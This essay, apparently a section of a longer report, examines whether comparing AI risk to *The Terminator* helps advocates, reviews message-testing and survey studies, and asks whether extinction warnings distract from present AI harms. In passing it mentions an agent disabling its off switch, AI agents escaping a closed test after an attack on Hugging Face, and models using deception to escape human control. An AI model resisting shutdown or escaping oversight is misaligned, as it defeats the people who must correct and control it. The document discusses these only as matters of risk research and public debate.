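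The comparison with *Jaws* is a good one, but people know that film exaggerates because biologists study real sharks and count attacks. Nobody has a similar record of superintelligent machines to set against *The Terminator*, so a sceptic has to argue from how AI works, as Zador and LeCun did.

Another version of the argument concerns where the fear comes from. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down people's arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Two speakers argued that culture and fiction had conditioned the public to fear AI, so the fear was not a rational assessment of the risks. Another attributed warnings of extinction to male anxiety about status. But six complained that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety.

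Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. If a man fears sharks in a bay only because he saw *Jaws* as a child, his fear is no evidence that the bay is dangerous, but there may still be a shark in it. Similarly, if most people got their fear of AI from films, a poll showing widespread fear would be weak evidence of danger. But that wouldn't weaken the calculation in which an agent disables its off switch, because the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's fear.

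Films have also depicted dangers that everyone accepts as real, such as asteroids and comets in *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* and nuclear war in *The Day After* (1983). Astronomers would not ignore an asteroid on course for Earth just because it closely resembled the plot of *Armageddon*.

How much a film should change anyone's mind about a danger depends on whether it would have been made if the danger weren't real. The producers of *The Terminator* needed an exciting story that would sell tickets, and they would presumably have made the film whether or not AI was dangerous. The film is therefore not evidence for or against the danger, and someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent before seeing it should still put it at 10 per cent afterwards.

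### The film as evidence

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from fiction. Yudkowsky had already used the term in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He complained that more than half the time when he raised the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

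When Yudkowsky asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they would object that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He thought they were treating the film as a historical case, as if the war had happened on another planet. Yet few viewers take such films literally, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet becomes self-aware. He did something similar himself when he defended the abilities of a Vernor Vinge character by protesting that the man had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the man did not exist.

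Stories are also a biased sample of possible futures. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun. Such an extinction could be far more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat the robots. Someone who learned about AI from films would have seen many wars that people can win, and would probably expect people to win a real one.

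A novelist also has to settle on specific details. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. A forecaster has to think like that, but nobody could enjoy a novel written that way. Each detail the novelist chooses makes the whole story less probable. If a plot depends on five independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 3 per cent.

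Yudkowsky makes the same point using bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, which means that it starts at odds of roughly one to 2¹⁰⁰. It takes 98 bits of evidence to raise the odds to one to four, and only seven more to make the plot about 97 per cent likely. The numbers are only illustrative, but nearly all the evidence is needed just to justify taking that particular possibility seriously. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is considering the possibility without first finding that evidence.

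This is a strong argument against believing in metal skeletons or a war that humans are winning by 2029. It is much weaker against the general claim that people may build systems that are more capable than they are and do not share their goals, because that claim has few details that could be wrong. The general claim still needs support from outside the film. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Associated Press wrote that the film now looked more like a forecast. The attack was real evidence that AI agents can get out of a closed test, but its strength as evidence did not depend on the film.

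Yudkowsky also worried about how a film frames a debate. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he compared to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. When a discussion starts from a robot war, people ask who will win and are less likely to ask what kinds of mind engineers could build or how much depends on early choices. This puts an advocate who has to begin by refuting the film at a disadvantage.

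He was probably too confident about the psychology. He wrote that a glimpse of a single word can strongly influence people's estimates of probability, and wondered how much havoc a two-hour film must cause. Young and Carpenter found that reminding people of killer-robot films made no significant difference to most Americans' views of autonomous weapons. They asked about opposition rather than probabilities, so their result doesn't refute him, but it also doesn't support the idea that a brief reminder of a film has a large effect.

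### Should advocates accept the comparison?

On the podcast in March 2021, Kelsey Piper objected to the comparison mostly because of its effect on listeners. She argued that people who imagine robots arriving with guns, and a lone time traveller to stop them, will think concern about AI is ridiculous. Sam Harris called the film scenario a straw man that the field's opponents use against it. Yudkowsky shared their irritation and also objected that the film sets the wrong terms for the discussion.

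Matthew Yglesias had asked Piper whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was "for real". skluug thought the honest answer was yes, apart from the time travel. On this view, the case for concern is that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. Storytellers and researchers find this scenario plausible for the same reasons.

skluug suspects that advocates deny the likeness because most people find the film silly and the advocates don't want to look silly too. The denial may not even work. People find the plot silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity, and that is also what the advocate is about to warn them of. A listener who hears that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, followed by a description of something very like *The Terminator*, may conclude that the speaker is hiding something.

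In addition, skluug argues that advocates are wasting free publicity. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how public interest in asteroids grew after people saw a comet hit Jupiter and two films about impacts came out. Work on tracking asteroids won support from both American parties at about that time. Ord was not optimistic that other catastrophic risks could follow the same route. Because people also saw a real impact in the news, it is hard to know how much the films contributed.

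Yglesias wrote about the subject in Slow Boring after a student who hoped to work on AI safety told him that most of his peers at a top school had never considered it. He included a short conversation that someone in the field could use at parties. When asked whether the work is about the Terminator, the researcher replies "Basically!" and then explains that the worry is Skynet's decision, not androids with shotguns. Yglesias also wanted more films, such as a hit based on Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, which would give journalists a chance to explain why Asimov's laws of robotics wouldn't work.

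Yglesias's weakest argument is that worried AI researchers ought to embrace the films because the films annoy complacent researchers. The annoyance shows that complacent researchers think the films frighten people, but not that the films actually do, or that frightened people would support anything useful. Yglesias also admits that he isn't sure how much public awareness matters.

skluug's post on the Effective Altruism Forum called it fundamentally dishonest to reject the Terminator comparison, and readers raised several objections. One commenter pointed out that busy people decide within moments whether an idea deserves their attention, before any careful discussion. If a comparison has both true and false implications, an advocate can reasonably stress the differences without lying. In a follow-up, skluug accepted some of the objections and conceded that the accusation of dishonesty had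 been too idealistic.

The same commenter thought the comparison would do the most damage among machine-learning engineers and policy officials, who tend to prefer practical subjects and whose help the field needs. These engineers and officials might also suspect that an advocate worries about AI because of a film, as the two speakers in *Why They Disagree* accused the public of doing. Another reader objected to the phrase "AI risk" because it also covers biased algorithms and mass surveillance, which are nothing like Skynet. skluug agreed and said the post was only about existential risk from misaligned systems.

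The most damaging objections were about the robots. A listener who hears "yes, like *The Terminator*" will probably picture a metal soldier standing on skulls, and may conclude that the solution is not to build such soldiers. Several readers also complained that the films spend hours on fights that humans win, which undermines a warning about a system that people could not fight. skluug replied that a robot army is an unlikely route to disaster but an easy one to imagine, and that flatly denying the comparison may leave the listener imagining nothing. Piper had suggested comparing AI to the cigarette company Philip Morris instead, but skluug doubted that anyone would learn from this what the danger was or how serious it might be.

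Some of this disagreement disappears if the advocate says which part of the film is relevant, as the researcher in Yglesias's conversation does. "Like Skynet, but without the robots" is a brief and fairly accurate description of a sudden takeover, but a bad one of the slower failure that Christiano expects. An advocate who mainly fears the slower failure can reject the comparison without being evasive.

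The dispute is also partly about the comparison's effects, which nobody involved had measured. One reader reported that, as far as he could tell, the comparison usually made the risk feel more real to people without making it seem less plausible. Piper thought it had harmed the field. Both were relying on their own conversations. Another reader proposed that advocates test their messages on the public, as marketing companies do, and researchers have since begun to do so.

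### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. On average, a respondent saw each message a little over three times. This method stops people from rating everything highly, a common problem when they score each message separately.

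Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. The three messages about children did almost equally well, so their success didn't depend much on the wording. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying it came last in every group. The scores appear in charts, and the text doesn't say how far apart the themes were.

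A ranking like this compares the 18 messages only with each other, so it can't show whether any of them is persuasive or would make people act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most successful theme in the test may therefore produce fewer letters to politicians than its rank suggests.

With only three messages for each theme, one bad message can also lower the average considerably. This happened to mental health, where respondents disliked a line about an AI therapist making the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. Extinction might also score higher with better messages. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how a message presented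 it, which makes a dramatic improvement less likely.

They work in advocacy and communications at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want public pressure for AI regulation. Because they take extinction seriously, they were unlikely to design a test so that extinction would fail, although the result supports the campaign they recommend. That campaign would use worries about jobs and children to bring about safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help prevent catastrophes. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

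Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, planned its own experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The organisation's randomised trial of March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms after reading about them. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. Jobs scored only 58. The two studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, perhaps because the earlier one compared how compelling the messages were and this one measured willingness to act, or because the countries differ.

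Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for extinction's poor results. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond less to dangers that they can't connect with their own lives. They admit that they infer this from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence about AI. *The Day After* is an obvious difficulty for the explanation, because it depicted mass death and still drew public attention to nuclear war. They reply that in 1983 many people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. The reply is plausible, but it means that reminders of death don't always put people off.

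They also discuss *The Terminator* and similar films, which they think help people imagine a loss of control but make it seem like a matter for superheroes. Their test compared subjects, so it can't show whether a reference to Skynet would help or harm a message about extinction. A direct test would give three groups the same explanation, except that one version would accept the comparison to the film, another would deny it, and the third wouldn't mention the film.

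### One victim or many

*The Terminator* shows a particular person in danger, which most warnings of extinction do not. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about a risk such as biased face recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim, and others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

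Concern rose after every kind of story, and it rose more when there was a single victim. The difference was statistically significant but very small, at 0.06 on the measure of concern (standard error 0.03, p = 0.016). An advocate who replaced statistics with a story about one person, such as Sarah Connor, could expect little extra concern from a single reading.

The researchers attribute the difference to vividness because participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and the effect largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for those ratings. A caption in their summary reverses the ratings, apparently by mistake. The vividness explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers could randomly assign the stories but not how vivid readers found them. People who were already more concerned may have found the stories more vivid.

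The story readers found most compelling was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. This is a reason to be cautious about judging a risk by how strongly a story about it affects us. The researchers don't claim that greater concern is always desirable, and they suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have raised too much concern about nuclear power.

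### An evening at Harvard

An audience that had an hour to think about the extinction warning received it much better. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' views before and after the event.

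About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

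Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow up the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing, but two people are too few to support much of an explanation.

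These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 per cent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so they were not typical of the public. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a similar question that did not assume companies would face little interference. Kestin and Soares discuss the limits of this comparison and acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker predict disaster may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey.

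The Harvard survey had no comparison group, such as a second audience that heard an equally good speaker argue that the danger is small. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), by contrast, participants answered questions before and after reading one of five sets of material, including a "Doomsday" set about severe, large-scale risks. Comparing the groups lets researchers separate the effect of the content from the effect of answering the same questions twice. The Harvard survey also ended with the event, so nobody knows whether the newcomers still held their new opinions a month later.

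Kestin and Soares calculate that the changes were 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if movement in either direction was equally likely. This is strong evidence that the audience became more worried. It doesn't show whether they were responding to a sound argument, a charming speaker or a wish to be polite, and it has no bearing on whether the true risk is nearer 5 per cent or 70. A skilful speaker arguing for a false claim for an hour would probably also have moved newcomers more than experts.

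## Does talk of extinction reduce public concern about present harms?

The evening at Harvard that Kestin and Soares describe left many people more worried about extinction. The distraction hypothesis, applied to the public, is that people would care more about wrongful arrests, deepfake abuse and discriminatory software if they heard less about extinction. Many people care about only extinction or only present harms, but that isn't evidence of distraction, because someone preoccupied with machine takeover may never have cared about face recognition.

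### How one worry could affect another

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema in July 2023, Blake Richards and three colleagues gave the usual reason to expect talk of extinction to distract from other problems. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it. If famous scientists and heads of companies keep talking about extinction, others may focus on it too. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which subjects would get less attention. Richards and his colleagues were partly worried about subjects outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war. If people made time to read about extinction by reading less about football, attention to present harms such as wrongful arrests wouldn't fall.

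Worry about extinction could also increase concern about present harms. Someone who reads that AI may escape human control could come to distrust AI in general, and then find it easier to believe that police software picks out the wrong people.

Researchers can test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms or makes them worry more about those too, by giving randomly chosen people something to read about extinction and comparing their concern about present harms with that of people who read nothing. Polls are less useful because people who distrust technology will tend to report both worries, so the two could be correlated even if each slightly reduced the other. Changes over time are also ambiguous, because the release of a powerful new model can draw attention to every kind of AI risk at once.

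### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each study, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

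Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI. Another read about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

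Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem was with how serious it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Participants in the third study gave all three ratings.

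The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale for the same question. On that scale, ratings rose by 0.31 points, about half as much relative to the scale's length, and the evidence for the rise was weaker.

If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about extinction should have rated immediate risks lower than people who read nothing. The table compares the two groups. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would be expected to look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The adjusted P values allow for the number of tests.

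| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

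Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the one in the first study is statistically significant after adjustment. Worry may therefore spread a little from one risk to another. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the same people gave all four ratings in the third study.

The fall in the second study is the best evidence for distraction. It is just short of statistical significance after adjustment, and it is psychologically plausible, since a biased hiring program may well seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the third study was larger and found a small rise. Judging by its P values, a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of the three ten-point ratings.

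The two results for impact differ by more than chance would usually explain, so a difference between the studies may have mattered. Half the participants in the second study were in Britain, and the article gives no separate results for them. Participants in the second study also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated every statement. If reading about extinction does make present harms seem less serious, the effect apparently disappears when the study design changes slightly.

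Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. Participants thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones and AI less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both about the same. Gilardi's claim goes a little beyond these ratings, because people can worry more about a less likely risk, as a parent might worry more about a car accident than a cold.

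Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, praised the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments had not persuaded him.

### What the ratings miss

People can rate one danger higher without rating another lower. Suppose a woman rates the danger of discriminatory software at 8 out of 10 and the danger of extinction at 4. After reading some headlines, she raises her rating for extinction to 6 and leaves the other at 8. By the measure that Hoes and Gilardi used, nothing has distracted her. But if she divides £100 between two charities, one for each danger, in proportion to her ratings, the one that fights discrimination now gets £57 instead of £67. She would have to give about £117 in total for it to still get £67.

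In the experiments, too, concern about extinction rose while concern about present harms stayed roughly the same. This rules out a large drop in how seriously people take present harms, but it doesn't show how they would divide a fixed amount of time or money between the two.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks by impact and to say whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and would sign one. The article lists these measures among its 19 outcomes but reports results only for the ratings. The ranking would be the better test of distraction because participants had to compare the risks. The petition questions would show whether the headlines made people more willing to act, but not which harm they had in mind, since they could sign out of fear of extinction or anger about bias. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, people had to choose,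 and extinction came last, but the test didn't compare people who had just read about extinction with people who had not.

The increase in rated capability is also hard to interpret. A headline about AI that could end humanity presents it as extremely powerful, and readers who believe that may think AI is more capable of everything, including spreading misinformation, without becoming more concerned about the people it harms.

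Reading five headlines in one sitting is also brief exposure, and the control group had already lived through a year of similar news. *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reports a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity and 22 per cent disagreed. If the news of 2023 had distracted the public from present harms, it would have distracted the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect. The Harvard audience heard about extinction for much longer, but was surveyed only about existential risk.

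The experiments also leave out competition for space in the news. On a real front page, a story about extinction can take the place of one about a wrongful arrest. A newspaper could therefore distract its readers from present harms even if no reader's concern changed in response to a headline. The news counts by Allaham and colleagues suggest that this effect is small, because so few articles about AI mentioned existential risk.

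The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the sample for gender and political ideology, but people who regularly answer online surveys may know more about AI and have more settled views than the general public.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, reasonably treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis that talk of extinction makes individuals less concerned about present harms. It leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

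### Searches and followers in 2023

Public interest in extinction rose suddenly in the spring of 2023, which made it possible to look for distraction outside an experiment. Between the open letter in March and the one-sentence statement in May, Yudkowsky argued in Time for shutting down AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers of AI. If the distraction hypothesis is right, interest in present harms should then have fallen, or at least grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

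Later that year an AI governance analyst, whose work was closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, looked for this effect in Google searches. Searches for most AI ethics advocates and organisations stayed about the same or rose after the surge. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by 0.5 standard deviations and those for AI ethics by 1.0, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

Such increases don't rule out distraction, because interest in all aspects of AI was growing, and interest in present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. The analyst therefore fitted a simple causal model to search data from January 2022 onwards. The model assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that affects both interest in extinction and interest in each present harm. Under that assumption, any connection that remains after adjusting for general interest is an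 effect of interest in extinction.

Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. Copyright was the main exception. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 0.4), roughly enough to move interest in copyright from its median to the 38th percentile. The estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1, and its interval just excluded zero, although the analyst didn't treat it as an exception. Two estimates were clearly positive, at 0.4 for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded.

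The result for copyright is weak evidence of distraction because most people who look up copyright aren't thinking about AI. Searches for copyright also rose by 1.3 standard deviations over the period, so if talk of extinction did reduce interest in it, other factors increased that interest by more.

The model's central assumption is also doubtful. A televised hearing about AI could lead people to look up both extinction and algorithmic bias on the same day, and the model would wrongly treat one search as the cause of the other. In Bender's case, the effect may be real, because her reply to the open letter gave reporters covering it a reason to quote her. But people who look her up may be more interested in the quarrel than in the exploited workers she wanted to discuss.

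As one check on the model, the analyst expected interest in extinction to increase searches for people who warn about it. The estimated effect was 0.3 for Stuart Russell, only 0.1 for Yudkowsky, whose article was part of the surge, and slightly negative for Paul Christiano. A model that barely detects an effect on searches for Yudkowsky could easily miss a modest effect on searches for people who campaign about bias.

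The analyst also counted Twitter followers. AI ethics advocates gained them at least as quickly during and after the surge as before it, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden large increase. In June 2023 Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that a "ghost story" was drawing attention away from the problem regulation needed to solve. Her own audience grew during the period she was complaining about, perhaps partly because she was among those arguing against the story. Follower counts, like the searches for Bender, measure interest in advocates and only indirectly in the harms they talk about.

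Extinction may never have held enough public attention to draw much away from other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even around the open letter, the statement of May 2023 and the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. Evidently a present harm could still attract public attention after more than two years of warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting concern.

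### What people tell pollsters

Polls can't isolate the effect of extinction warnings, but they show that present harms have remained among people's main worries about AI. The clearest evidence comes from people who answer in their own words, since a list of options can suggest fears they didn't have. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two thirds of the more than 10,000 Americans surveyed did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. The last could include fear of an AI takeover, but it could equally be a complaint about unsupervised companies.

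When pollsters do offer a list of concerns, fears about work, deception and relationships are very common. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Trippenbach and colleagues found that 77 per cent of Americans worried that AI would be used to cause political chaos, and 71 per cent that it would put too many people permanently out of work. Futurism reported a survey of more than 1,400 Californians in which deepfakes were the top concern. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported that 49 per cent of Americans expected AI to cause significant job losses, and that the share concerned about AI had risen from 30 to 33 per cent in a year.

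Job loss counts as a present harm in this dispute, but many people who fear it are predicting future losses. King's College London research published in May 2026 found widespread fear in Britain about AI's effect on jobs and society, though people were somewhat less concerned about their own jobs. Like people who fear extinction, they were therefore worrying partly about something that had not happened to them. The public distinguishes present from future harms much less clearly than researchers do in their arguments.

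The share of American workers concerned that AI might eliminate their job or reduce their hours hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. YouGov found it was 35 per cent in July 2023, 35 per cent in March 2024, 34 per cent in August 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction increasingly distracts people from present harms. But the series begins after the extinction statement of May 2023, so it can't show whether the original surge of warnings reduced concern.

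Fear of losing control is also widespread when pollsters ask about it. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a survey of 1,509 Americans in the summer of 2025, 85 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". Respondents could have been thinking of something like Skynet, or of software that rejects job applicants without anyone checking. A multi-country poll by Public First, which GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, is closer to the film's scenario. Its most common concerns included lost jobs, misuse and loss of human control over advanced systems, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The public was thus concerned about both a takeover and work, as one would expect if worry about one spreads to the other or if the two are independent.

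AI may have more trouble competing with other subjects for public concern than present harms have competing with extinction. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. This fits poorly with the fear that extinction warnings would draw attention away from subjects such as climate change. It also means that campaigners against biased software and campaigners against extinction could both gain far more public attention from other subjects than from each other.

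### A reported fall in concern

According to an online essay from 2026, the same survey found that concern about losing control of AI had nearly halved in two years, from 67 to 36 per cent. If this were true, it would help test the distraction hypothesis, because a sharp fall in one worry should free attention for the others.

The Seismic Foundation's own statements don't support the figure. Its announcement of *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the report on the survey, lists seven main findings, including worry about AI replacing human relationships (60 per cent) and about mass unemployment (57 per cent). None is a fall in concern about loss of control. Four months later, Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at the foundation, and their co-authors cited the same report when they wrote that this concern was holding steady at around 60 per cent in various polls. They also mentioned that some other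 polls suggested a decline in concern about AI harms.

A June 2025 survey also can't show a two-year fall without an earlier poll for comparison. If that poll used a different question, the wording could explain much of the difference, since Verasight's 85 per cent and the 60 per cent that Trippenbach and colleagues give are far apart. Without the original questions, the fall from 67 to 36 per cent shouldn't count as evidence for or against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

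### The warnings of September 2026

All these polls predate the public warnings from Anthropic employees in September 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that month that AI companies were already worried about public hostility, especially to data centres, before the warnings. A Gallup poll in May had found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. Local complaints are about electricity bills, water and noise. If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, opposition to data centres should weaken as the warnings spread.

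The King's College London study could provide a similar test in Britain because it was the first wave of a regular survey and its sample of 2,000 represents the general public. A later wave will show whether fear about jobs has fallen since the warnings. Even if it has, the warnings might not be the cause, because people might also worry less if fewer of them were losing their jobs.

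## Has talk of extinction redirected policy, money or research?

Talk of extinction could displace work on present harms even if, as in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, it does little to reduce public concern about them. A person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a two-day summit can cover only so many topics, a foundation can give away only so much money in a year, and a researcher has time for only so many papers.

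Joy Buolamwini argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. Testing this claim requires estimating what legislators, donors and researchers would have done if they had heard less about extinction, not just measuring how much of a programme or budget it took up.

### Bletchley Park and Washington

Policy displacement would mean that officials dropped, delayed or weakened a measure against a present harm because they were occupied with extreme risks. The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists four roundtables on risks. One covered misuse, including biological and cyber attacks, another covered unpredictable leaps in what AI can do, and a third covered loss of control. The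 fourth covered bias, election disruption, crime, online safety and global inequality together. Three of the four were about extreme risks, but only the one on loss of control at all resembled the Skynet scenario.

Two days before the AI summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals objected to it in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations among the signatories. The letter's signatories called the summit a closed event, too concerned with remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. As examples of people harmed by AI, they gave workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants judged by their postcode, and communities under biometric surveillance or discredited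 predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped coordinate the letter, said British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

The letter contains two complaints, one about the summit's subject and one about its guest list. Only the first concerns extinction. The second would also apply to a summit on biased hiring software if the companies that sell the software dominated it. Critics did have some access. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a signatory of the letter, attended both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (Kak, 2023), she warned government leaders and company executives that they risked entrenching the dominance of a handful of firms.

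The UK government had answered the complaint about the summit's subject in advance. In its introduction to the summit, it defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing many types of harm, but limited the summit to misuse and loss of control. It denied that this minimised misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. It said that the OECD, the Council of Europe and other bodies were already working on those problems, and that Britain was addressing them at home through its white paper on AI regulation. The summit was meant to complement this work without repeating it.

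This defence is reasonable in principle, but it depends on the other bodies having enough authority to act, and the white paper had not led to a law. Ana Valdivia, an academic whose reaction the University of Oxford (2023) published, thought the roundtables had shown that Britain needed regulation, and pointed out that Sunak considered it too early to legislate.

Sunak's reluctance also makes it harder to blame talk of extinction, which produced no British law either. The loss-of-control roundtable ended with calls for rigorous testing in secure conditions and more work on how control might be lost, according to Sidley's *‘World-First’ Agreement on AI Reached* (2023). A few days earlier, Sunak had said that the danger was not a present threat. Present harms lost time on the programme, and perhaps some prestige, but the summit's critics did not name a measure that the government had dropped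 to make room for talk of extinction.

On the day the letter came out, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that covered both sets of concerns. The opening of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) mentions fraud, discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers, stifled competition and threats to national security. Its eight principles include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and the text lists hiring, housing and healthcare among the areas where AI had deepened discrimination. The order also defined a class of powerful models that might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or might use deception to escape human control.

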